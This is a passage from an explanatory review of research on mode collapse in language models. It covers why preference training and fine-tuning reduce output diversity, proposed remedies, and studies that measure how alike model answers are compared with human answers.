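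### Targets with a single peak

GX-Chen and colleagues make a more general claim, which doesn't depend on a majority or on biased raters. They argue that the usual settings of the objective specify a target in which one kind of answer has nearly all the probability, so a model collapses when the algorithm works as specified.

Part of the problem is that β is often very small. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value, far below the range that Slocum and colleagues give. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, training makes it e^100 times as likely as the other, which is more than 10^43. No reward model is accurate enough to justify giving a gap of 0.1 that much weight.

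Raising β is not a simple fix. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1, and the starting model is about 6.7 times as likely to give the familiar answer. After training, the two are equally probable only if β is about 0.13. A higher β makes the familiar answer more likely, and a lower β favours the better one. No single value of β can balance every pair of answers.

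Engineers had often blamed the narrowing on the asymmetry of the KL penalty, and some proposed reversing its direction. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from simple distributions, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks, and does not necessarily hold for a model flexible enough to represent both. When the penalty's weight, β, is low or the rewards are equal, the target can have one dominant peak with either direction.

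Training on checkable tasks normally gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. Because correct answers get equal rewards, the optimal model keeps the starting model's odds between them, whatever β is. If the starting model solves a problem with algebra 15 times as often as with a diagram, the optimal model does too. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they call a target diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability. If narrowing means a loss of variety compared with the base model, this is not narrowing, because the imbalance was already there.

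Their own experiment showed more narrowing than this result implies. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, with full reward for either. Under standard training, at several values of β, all but one of the runs settled on a single number, mostly 1, which the base model preferred. Under the formula, the trained model would have kept the base model's odds, so unless those odds were already extreme, the optimum alone does not explain the narrowing.

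Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that the cause might lie in the path of training rather than its end point. A model learns from the answers it produces, so the answers it gives more often have more effect on its training. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another 30% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Both correct answers beat the average by the same amount, but the more common one is reinforced twice as much. This makes it more common still, so it then receives an even larger share of the reinforcement. The loop slows as wrong answers disappear, because no answer is then much better than average, but by that time the two correct answers may already be far out of balance.

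The KL penalty changes the objective and gives training a definite point to converge to, the optimum above, so Sinha and colleagues go a little too far in regarding it as merely holding this process back. With a very small β, however, the pull toward that optimum is weak, and training may end before it has any effect.

The four accounts attribute the narrowing to different causes: the KL penalty, the preference data, the scale of the rewards and the maximization of expected reward. The accounts may be compatible, since all four causes could act together on one model. Slocum and colleagues, for instance, do not want to abolish the KL penalty, and without it the collapse would be worse. None of these papers measures how much each cause contributes to the narrowing of a commercial assistant.

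### Changing the objective or the data

Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which loosens the penalty without discarding it. The penalty combines the model's entropy, which is higher when its answers are more varied, with the probability that the starting model assigns to those answers. Engineers control both with one number, so they cannot encourage more variety without also pushing the model to stay closer to its starting point. Soft Preference Learning gives each quantity its own weight.

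The entropy weight then determines the exponent in the majority formula, in place of β. With an entropy weight of 1 and equal starting odds, an 80 to 20 preference produces answers in the proportion 80 to 20. However, raising the weight flattens the whole distribution that standard training would have produced, so bad answers gain probability along with unpopular ones.

They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, generating 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Across nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, it gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. A standard DPO model asked twice for a two-sentence story about a doctor wrote about a Dr. Amelia both times. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories turned into fragments of computer code, while the new method wrote mostly readable stories about a Dr. Alanna and a Dr. Emma Hughes. The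 extra variety helped on hard mathematics problems when the model had up to 128 attempts, but standard DPO did best on easy and medium ones.

Full proportional representation did not work well in practice. Quality fell as the entropy weight rose, so the best results came from a weight between the usual setting and 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method gives a bonus to each answer in a batch that scores above a threshold. The bonus exactly offsets how much less likely the answer is under the starting model than the most likely good answer, so all the good answers have equal probability in the target distribution. On the task with 1 and 2, the model learned in many runs to give both numbers about equally often. Sinha and colleagues aim for a similar result by dividing each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the batch.

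The gains were smaller on open-ended questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real chat prompts and counted the functionally distinct answers it gave. The base model averaged 4.0, standard training gave 3.9 to 4.0, and the new method gave 4.1 or 4.6 depending on the version. But the answers' spread in meaning, measured by embedding distance, fell from 0.22 in the base model to about 0.19 under every method.

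In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) studied the role of data in supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate its examples, including how varied they are, and the examples used to train assistants cover a narrower range of subjects than the web. They showed this with fine-tuning sets restricted to 5, 14 or 48 story topics. The fewer topics in the set, the fewer the fine-tuned model wrote about.

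Their remedy separates what an answer is about from how it is written. During the original training on web text, they put short tags before each passage, giving its topic, place, people and so on. During fine-tuning, the model sees tags with every example answer but does not learn from them, so the probabilities it assigns to different tags stay roughly the same. When a user asks for a story, the model first produces tags, such as "Baghdad" and a character's name, and then writes a story to fit them.

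The entropy of a 2.5-billion-parameter model's stories, averaged over eight features such as location and genre, was 8.56 before fine-tuning and 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning. With tags it was 8.30, which closes about 85% of the gap. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Springer and colleagues conclude that the collapse is "not an unavoidable consequence of post-training". But the tags have to be there from the start. A 1-billion-parameter model that got them only in fine-tuning recovered less than half as much variety. A company would therefore have to retrain its models from the beginning, and nobody has shown that the method works on a model as large as a commercial assistant.

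Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used no special method. They measured how often two of a model's answers to the same question match, divided by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means human levels of variety. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four small assistants started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on real responses, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning moved the ratios toward 1 from both sides.

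They also proved that the difference between the two matching rates is at most the square root of the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's. A model that imitates a population closely enough must therefore be about as varied as that population. The result covers only imitation, and preference training can still move a model away from the distribution it learned.

### Variety that survives training

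Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. A model that has collapsed onto one joke about coffee will tell that joke each time someone asks for one. If someone asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most likely reply is a list, and lists of jokes usually contain different jokes. The researchers tried this on a range of commercial and open models. The table gives average diversity scores, where 100 would mean that the answers had nothing in common.

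| Task | One answer per request | A list of five | A list of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method recovers about two thirds of a base model's diversity. But most of the improvement in its table comes from asking for a list, and the probabilities add a smaller amount. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left the method out of its main comparison because it did no better than a plain request for every possible answer. In one test with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage with the plain request and 87% with a version that added probabilities. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once increased variety but did not close the gap between tuned models and their base models.

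*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows a clear contrast between describing a distribution and sampling from it. The researchers gave GPT-4o a distribution and asked it to draw one option at a time, 200 times. When the target was 50%, 30% and 20%, it chose the first option 98% of the time. When the target was 70% and 30%, it never chose the second. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of its answers, and when told not to pick 42, it switched to 37.

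The same model could describe these distributions almost perfectly. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the target. The error was 0.03 when the model described the whole distribution in one answer, but around 0.5 when it drew options one at a time. Explaining the problem to the model or having it reason step by step made little difference to the higher error. Raising the temperature could not help much either. In some cases the model gave its first choice so much probability that a 70 to 30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

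The failure also occurs without preference training. Base models were poor at this task, with average errors of about 0.2, and tuned versions were worse in all three open families that Jang and colleagues compared. Mistral's error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after tuning, although its published recipe includes supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF. The majority and typicality formulas therefore cannot fully explain the failure. Choosing a number at random is also an odd request that people handle badly, so the result may not fully apply to stories and advice.

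*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale, in about 1.1 million poems by 16 models. As a whole, the poems rely heavily on stock words, opening phrases and rhymes, but the rarer poems are very diverse, and each model has a distinctive vocabulary. A user who reads ten poems is unlikely to see any of the unusual ones.

These results suggest that post-training changes which answer a model gives when asked for one, without erasing what the base model learned about the range of possible answers. This is encouraging for anyone who sees the narrowing as an engineering fault, because restoring access to that knowledge is easier than teaching it again.

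### Whether a fixable fault needs a theory of power

Many engineers would infer from this that the narrowing needs no theory of power. An exponent turns a 55 to 45 preference into 88 to 12, and no rater, manager or institution asked for 88. Engineers chose β to stop models from producing nonsense that happens to score well. If a second weight, a bonus or a set of tags can restore the lost variety, then describing the mechanism seems to leave nothing for Foucault to explain.

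Developers also have their own reasons to want more variety. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way for users to control how varied a model's samples are, points out that a collapsed model is hard to improve by reinforcement learning because it keeps producing variants of one solution and so gets no new information from the rewards. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) raises the same concern about automated research and mathematical proof, where repeated attempts are useful only if they differ. These engineers regard sameness as a defect and are trying to remove it, whereas a school that normalized its pupils would be pleased to see them become alike.

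This argument is strong against one version of the critics' view, that companies narrow their models in order to make language uniform, but much weaker against critics who are concerned with the standard itself. Besides β, the optimum depends on the starting distribution and the reward, and both come from people. The starting distribution depends on whose writing a company collected, and the reward depends on whom it hired to compare answers and what it told them to look for. Unlike the town with one bakery, preference training has a standard, and its purpose is to move answers toward that standard.

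Typicality bias even gives the critics some help, because the term an engineer would call a bias in the data can also be described as a norm. That term, α · log π_ref(y), makes how usual an answer is part of the measure of how good it is. If Zhang and colleagues are right, raters unknowingly treat frequency as a reason for approval, which Canguilhem said nobody could justify. The training algorithm then makes the frequent answer more frequent.

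Like Rios-Sialer's stray reward, these remedies require someone to choose a standard. GX-Chen and colleagues make all answers above a threshold equally likely, so someone has to decide which answers are good enough. Foucault's officials did something similar when they set a bandwidth of the acceptable. Skobelev and colleagues can match a model to any population whose answers they have, but their theorem doesn't show which population to choose. Once a workable remedy exists, leaving a model narrow is also a decision, though for now a company could reasonably decline the remedies because they lower quality or need more computing.

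Slocum and colleagues take their method from voting theory, and they share the critics' worry that models may reinforce dominant views at the expense of minorities. Their hypothetical survey shows the limits of a technical fix. A model with proportional representation would recommend a higher minimum wage 55% of the time and lower taxes on the wealthy 10% of the time, as its raters did. If the company had hired raters with those two shares reversed, the model would mostly recommend the tax cut, but its effective number of answers would be the same.

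## How alike the outputs of language models are

Critics and engineers disagree about why language models repeat themselves, but both assume the effect is large. The best-known evidence for it is in *Artificial Hivemind*, which also warns that exposure to repetitive answers could make human thought more uniform. In September 2026 Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed that evidence and concluded that it does not establish the effect, partly because it includes no answers from people. Other studies from 2026 do compare models with people, and some of them avoid the disputed measurements.

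### Fifty answers to each of a hundred requests

To test models on real requests, Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English messages to GPT-4 from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4o to pick out those that allow more than one good answer. About 26,000 did, and more than half of these asked for creative writing. They then chose 100 of the requests, sent each one 50 times to more than 70 models, and compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

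For each model and request, the similarity between the 50 answers was averaged over all pairs, and this average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers to the same request, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the two models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, averaged 0.81.

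Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked for a description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. But advertising copy is also formulaic when people write it, and two models from the same company may share most of their training.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the answers of different models mix. For each request, they pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and took the 50 that were most alike, which came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if the models were interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of them. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models still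 differ noticeably, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers.

### Scores for answers that people like equally

*Artificial Hivemind* also tests how well models that score answers reflect human ratings when people's tastes differ. For 50 of the requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers, which gave 31,250 judgements. The researchers compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four models acting as judges. The scores tracked the average human rating less well when people considered the answers about equally good, and when people disagreed most about them.

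Part of this drop would occur with any imperfect instrument. A bathroom scale that is off by a kilo or two will rank a group of adults fairly well and a team of jockeys badly, because the jockeys' weights differ by less than the scale's error. Similarly, a reward model with a constant amount of error will look worse on answers whose human ratings are close together. The result therefore does not show that reward models have particular difficulty judging matters of taste.

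Either way, the effect on training is the same. If people like two answers equally but the reward model scores one half a point higher, preference training at a low β can almost eliminate the other. This could make a single model repeat answers that raters don't prefer to the alternatives. It would make different companies' models favour the same answers only if their reward models erred in the same direction, which the study did not test.

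### Two clusters or one river

In its most famous result, *Artificial Hivemind* plotted 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models as points on a plane and found two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. But a two-dimensional plot of embeddings leaves out most of the differences between them. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, two dimensions captured between 25% and 41% of the variation, depending on the topic.

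They grouped the full embeddings in three ways and found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic. That is more than two, but the range is so wide that the number of clusters is a poor measure of the number of ideas. Their other check, which didn't use embeddings, is more informative. They had a language model read every answer about time and note what the answer compared time to. They did this for their own 750 answers and for 2,150 answers that the original researchers had collected from 43 models.

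| Time compared to | 15 models, all answers | 15 models, answers with only one metaphor | 43 original models, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| A thief | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

(An answer that offers several metaphors counts once for each of them, so the shares for all answers from the 15 models add up to more than 100%.)

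So the river is even more dominant than the original description suggested, and there is not really a weaver cluster. Among answers that give only one metaphor, nearly all use the river, and the effective number of metaphors is 1.86, lower than the 2 that a pair of equal clusters would give. Schaeffer and colleagues stress the long tail of rarer comparisons because they show that models can produce alternatives without retraining. But most of that tail comes from five models that tend to answer with a list, and 26 of the 37 metaphors never occur as the only one in an answer.

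Time is also a topic on which answers are unusually alike. The reanalysis covers twelve topics, chosen before any data was collected, and a language model sorted 100 answers on each topic by their main idea. The most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time and 72% of answers about change, but only 24% for food and 23% for nature. The average over the twelve topics was 39%. Any single figure for how alike models are therefore depends heavily on the topics they are asked about.

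### Why a similarity score needs a baseline

Random pairs of responses are a poor baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8. They score only 0.1 or 0.2 because they answer different requests, such as one for a blurb about an invented religion and another about what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen, and so share no topic, vocabulary or format. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher, whoever wrote them.

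Schaeffer and colleagues measured how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. They grouped the answers by idea in two ways, by clustering their embeddings and by having a language model label the texts. The typical similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 with clusters and 0.70 with labels, not far below 0.8. Similarity exceeded 0.8 in 32% of these pairs with clusters and 20% with labels.

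Some similarity remains after this correction. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of pairs of outputs from a single model had a similarity above 0.8, even under sampling settings meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

This ratio is an imperfect measure of the excess because the baseline has two errors with opposite effects. The different-idea pairs exclude all repetition of ideas, but any real group of writers would repeat some, and many people asked about time would also think of a river. The excess over a realistic human group would therefore be smaller. The different-idea pairs also all come from language models, so any style the models share raises the baseline and hides some of the sameness. Measuring these errors would require answers from people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some through a crowdsourcing site but gave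 up on them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

### Rewording the request

Jiang and colleagues concluded that the repetition has to be fixed in training, so that users need not do anything. Their evidence was that min-p, a rule for choosing the next token that is meant to increase variety, left most of the repetition in place. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling rule does not show that every other remedy short of training will fail, especially since human evaluations of min-p had already found no gain in diversity.

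They also tested a simpler remedy, rewording the request in five ways. One version asked for an original metaphor without clichés, another told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most language models would say and do something else. All five versions made the embeddings of the answers more varied. With the poet instruction, the pooled answers spread over roughly 120 effective dimensions instead of 44.

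The models stopped writing the same sentence, but they may have been expressing much the same ideas in new words. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The labelling model also failed to classify about twice as many answers as before, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good.

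Results on fiction are less encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), neither telling a model what to avoid nor raising the temperature did much to diversify its stories. A provider can add a better-worded instruction to every request without any effort from users, but the benefit seems to depend on the task.

### Comparisons with people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of model and human answers so far in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They selected 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each prompt had about three answers from different people. They collected 50 answers to every prompt from each of 23 models. The table gives the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt.

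| Who wrote the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

These figures support the main objection to *Artificial Hivemind*. In the reanalysis, answers to unrelated requests had a typical similarity of 0.11. Roughly speaking, answering the same request raises this to 0.66 for two people and 0.75 for two models, so most of the similarity between models comes from answering the same question. But the remaining difference is consistent, since 245 of the 253 possible pairs of models were more alike than the people were. The eight exceptions all involved very small models whose non-English answers broke down into nonsense.

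The larger gap, between 0.857 and 0.657, is harder to interpret because it compares one model with several people. One person who answered the same question 50 times might also be repetitive. Davey and colleagues defend the comparison by noting that people normally hear from many others but may consult a single assistant. That is a good reason to care about the gap, but the gap doesn't measure how much more repetitive a model is than a person.

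They also checked that the gap did not depend on the embeddings. Two other embedding models gave the same result in all 13 languages, and so did the share of four-character sequences that two answers have in common. That share averaged 27.5% for answers from one model and 13.3% for answers from different people. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, but cutting every text to 500 characters hardly changed the share.

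Davey and colleagues did not run the same checks on the comparison between different models, which they report with only one embedding model and without correcting for length. Volunteers also vary in how much effort they make. If one person writes two lines and another writes an essay, their answers will look diverse for reasons unrelated to their ideas, while assistants reliably produce several tidy paragraphs. This difference could account for some of the 0.09 gap between models and people.

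The study supplies part of the missing baseline by including human answers to the same prompts, but it has only about three per prompt, too few to show how often people choose the most popular idea. It also includes only models with downloadable weights, and none of the assistants that most people use.

Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. The variety in the models' answers probably reflects weak Basque more than originality, since Basque is among the languages these models translate into worst. In the other languages too, the better a model translated into a language, the more alike its answers in that language were compared with people's. If this association holds, better coverage of smaller languages could make models' answers in them more repetitive.

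Two other studies compare models with people without relying on embeddings. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* took prompts and stories from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction and had models write from the same prompts. Annotators saw a reference story and two others, and chose which of the two had a narrative more like the reference. They judged the models' stories much more alike than the human ones, especially when a single model had written them.

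In the other study, Parikh's census of one-word answers, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. The 87 models from major laboratories agreed with each other at least as much as the whole set did, so small, crude models do not explain the result. The models also agreed on their second choices. When models were asked to name a condiment and did not say ketchup, they said mustard 91% of the time.

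### The same names in thousands of stories

Repetition is also easy to count in character names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five things, shown in pictures or named in a list, in a set order, but the models were free to name the characters. On average, a model gave its most common name to 21% of the characters it named, and its five most common names to 45%.

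The researchers compared these names with official registers. In the French stories, 16.6% of named characters were called Leo. Leo was also the most popular name for babies born in France in 2020, but only 0.7% of them received it. In the English stories, the most common name was Elara, at 18%, while the most popular name in the American data for 2008 was Jacob, at 0.7%. Novelists do not name characters in proportion to births, so stories by people would have been a better comparison, though it seems unlikely that authors working independently would call almost a fifth of their characters Elara.

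This is strong evidence that individual models repeat themselves, but more mixed evidence that different models give the same answers. The 20 models in the study are versions of ten underlying models. Versions of the same model differ in, for example, whether they accept images or reason before answering. For seven of the ten, the most common name in at least one version was Leo, Elara or Elias, and these seven come from six companies. But two models from the same company, Google, differed from each other, with Tiber most common in Gemma and Elias in Gemini.

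When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of its 20 most common character names and told it not to use them, the models began to overuse other names. Gemma named 44 characters Hemlock in about 200 stories. Some of the replacements were also shared between models. Zephyr, for example, became one of the three most common names in models from Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI. The ban also led models to invent more names, and the share of English names found in the American register fell from 52% to 20%. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help.

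The successful method separated the choice of names from the story and used a form of verbalized sampling. The model wrote the story with blanks and proposed five sets of names to fill them, each with a probability, and a program drew one set according to those probabilities. This alone reduced the chance that two characters share a name by 89%.

### How much sameness the evidence establishes

Repetition within a single model is well established. It appears in names, one-word answers and metaphors, human readers notice it too, and the finding does not depend on embeddings. Models also agree with one another more than people do, at least on stories and simple choices. That agreement ranges from near unanimity when they name a tree to a modest tendency in metaphors about nature. The evidence is much weaker for advice, explanations and other long practical answers, because embeddings are a poor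 measure of whether ideas are similar and there are few human-written answers for comparison.

None of these comparisons with people measures narrowing in the strict sense, since a base model may also be less varied than people are.

### Why agreement between companies does not show a shared norm

Models agree partly because some requests have an obvious answer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people would also agree if asked to complete "as busy as a". A model that copied human habits perfectly would give the obvious answer most of the time. The ancient comparison of time to a river was common in human writing long before language models existed, so if models from five companies all used it, that would not show that the companies hold their models to the same standard. But obvious answers cannot explain why models agree more than people do.

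The companies also train their base models on much of the same public text. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that when the prompt included a few examples or imitated a conversation with an assistant, most of the base models' metaphors used a small set of comparisons, especially to rivers and thieves. Metaphors from different base models were very similar for some topics, such as doubt and language, and less similar for others, such as nostalgia and hope. Since the effect depended on the prompt, the researchers suggest that a base model may contain several common patterns, and that the wording of a request or the examples used in later training bring out one of them.

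The lighthouses seem to have a different source. Hamilton and Mimno found that eleven words, including Elias, lighthouse and clockmaker, occur in 88.3% of the stories they generated. These words are uncommon in published fiction and pretraining text, but they appear in preference data that all current developers have probably used. Lighthouse stories are a small minority even there. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report 3,053 of them in the post-training data of one open model. If several companies trained on the same few thousand stories, their models could all write about lighthouses often without anyone at those companies intending it.

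Preference data contain judgements by definition, but this does not mean that somebody approved of every feature of those stories. A rater who prefers a well-written story set in a lighthouse to a clumsy one set in an office has not decided that stories ought to have lighthouses. In training, a model can learn to favour the setting along with the quality that the rater was judging.

Models may also resemble one another because developers train them on other models' answers, either deliberately or because generated text has spread across the web. Jiang and colleagues mention this and shared data as possible causes but tested neither. Such training would complicate the argument about norms, because a standard set by one company's raters could reach a second company's model through copied answers, even if the second company never adopted that standard or checked anything against it.

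The explanation closest to the critics' view is that companies hire similar raters and give them similar instructions. If the raters at two companies share a slight preference, the amplification that Slocum and colleagues describe could turn it into near unanimity in both models. The models would then have a shared standard, and this may well be part of the explanation. But shared data or copied answers would produce the same similarity scores, so researchers cannot tell these explanations apart by taking more measurements of similarity.

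An experiment could test whether the raters' standards produce the agreement. Researchers could train copies of one base model on the same prompts and candidate answers, using judgements from a different group of raters for each copy, where the groups had different tastes or instructions. If the raters' standards produce the agreement, the copies should differ in whatever the raters disagreed about. If the copies all still wrote about rivers and lighthouses, the cause would have to be something they had in common, such as the base model or the candidate answers.

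## Which stage of training reduces diversity

Many critics trace the norm to preference training, because people's judgements of what makes a good answer enter the model at that stage. If most of the narrowing happens at another stage, they would need to criticize that stage instead.

Researchers suspected early on that preference training reduces diversity. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post, the pseudonymous researcher Janus described repetitive outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Asked "are bugs real?", the model replied almost every time that there was no one answer. Asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. Janus attributed this to RLHF but later published a correction, because OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*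 (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) then made a controlled comparison and found that a model's summaries were much less varied after RLHF than after SFT alone. RLHF became the usual explanation for the loss of diversity.

According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, text-davinci-002 was trained by SFT on human-written examples and on model answers with high scores. Preferences therefore still influenced it, because they determined which answers it copied. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF. When researchers at the AI company Conjecture repeated Janus's test on text-davinci-003 in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, the model no longer fixated on 97. A commenter objected that they had looked only at the choice of a single word. A model can have many options at every word and still end every story with a wedding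 party, and the commenter found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than those of text-davinci-002.

Kirk and colleagues measured variety across whole texts. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries and then by RLHF. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning, but they contradicted or implied one another about as often as before. Increasing the KL penalty reduced variety further, the opposite of what the formula for the optimum predicts.

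The study did not include a base model, so it could not show how much variety SFT had already removed. It also found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF when models followed general instructions. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, failed on longer answers. The training data may also explain the result. The summariser had learned from many human writers, but the instruction-following model had learned from the answers of one other model, text-davinci-003. If that had already made its answers repetitive, RLHF would have had little variety left to remove.

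### Three routes from one base model

The Allen Institute published its Olmo 3 models after each stage of training, so researchers can trace the loss of diversity stage by stage. Karouzos and colleagues did this for 13 models with 7 billion parameters each, on 15 tasks including school mathematics, programming, fiction and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers varied in wording, meaning (by embedding distance) and logic (by how often they contradicted each other). They also calculated the Vendi Score.

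All 13 models come from the same base model, by three routes:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million examples from just two teachers, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three kinds of training, but their SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models.
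- **RL-Zero** models skipped SFT and DPO, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's and averaged over the tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

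On both routes that include it, SFT accounts for the largest loss. The Instruct row understates this because the developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety in SFT, rather than from the base model. The second round of SFT restored 24 points, and DPO then removed 23. Karouzos and colleagues credit the recovery mainly to the wider range of sources, though they note that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

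Preference training can also reduce diversity substantially. DPO removed little from the Think model because little was left, but it removed more than a third of what remained in a model that still had 62% of its variety. Both routes ended with almost the same amount. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affect when and how suddenly a model loses its variety, but perhaps not how much it finally keeps. They recommend drawing SFT examples from more teachers, and think that keeping more variety would also require changing the training objective. No route applied DPO directly to the base model, so the experiment cannot show how much preference training alone would narrow a model.

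The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives embedding distances along the Instruct route.

| Task | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Stories | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Contested topics | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| School mathematics | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Preference training narrowed the news summaries more than any other stage did, which fits the earlier result on Reddit posts. In stories and contested topics, which matter more to the critics, about 80% of the loss in diversity occurred before DPO began. In school mathematics, DPO increased diversity. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, then removed nearly as much diversity as SFT had and left the model with one dominant way of reaching those answers.

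The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because their training did not turn them into good assistants. They solved between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Their stories were about as good as the base model's, since nothing in their training rewarded good stories. The variety they kept therefore does not prove that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety.

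The ranking differs in other model families. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the effective number of options the older OLMo 2 models had for each next token on a story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this number fell by 42.3% with SFT and 20.5% with DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it fell by 14.9% with SFT and 25.6% with DPO. In Parikh's census of one-word answers, the largest shift toward the common answers came at SFT. It seems that SFT can narrow a model as much as preference training, and often more, but that the balance depends on the data, the task and the model.

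Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning leads a Think model to the same answer every time. They made the models answer without it and concluded that variety did not return. That holds for mathematics and programming, but their figures include exceptions. For example, the embedding distance between summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also became much worse. A judge preferred them to the reference summary 13% of the time, down from 38%, so some of the regained variety probably came from summaries that were bad in different ways.

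### Lost mistakes and lost alternatives

Some of the variety in a base model's outputs is worth losing. Suppose the model answers the same sum 16 times, gets it right eight times and makes eight different mistakes. Training that removed only the mistakes would make the answers both more alike and more accurate.

On tasks where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in embedding distance among all the answers with the fall among the correct ones. If the two falls are equal, training has narrowed the range of correct answers. If the distance has fallen among all the answers but not among the correct ones, training has removed errors.

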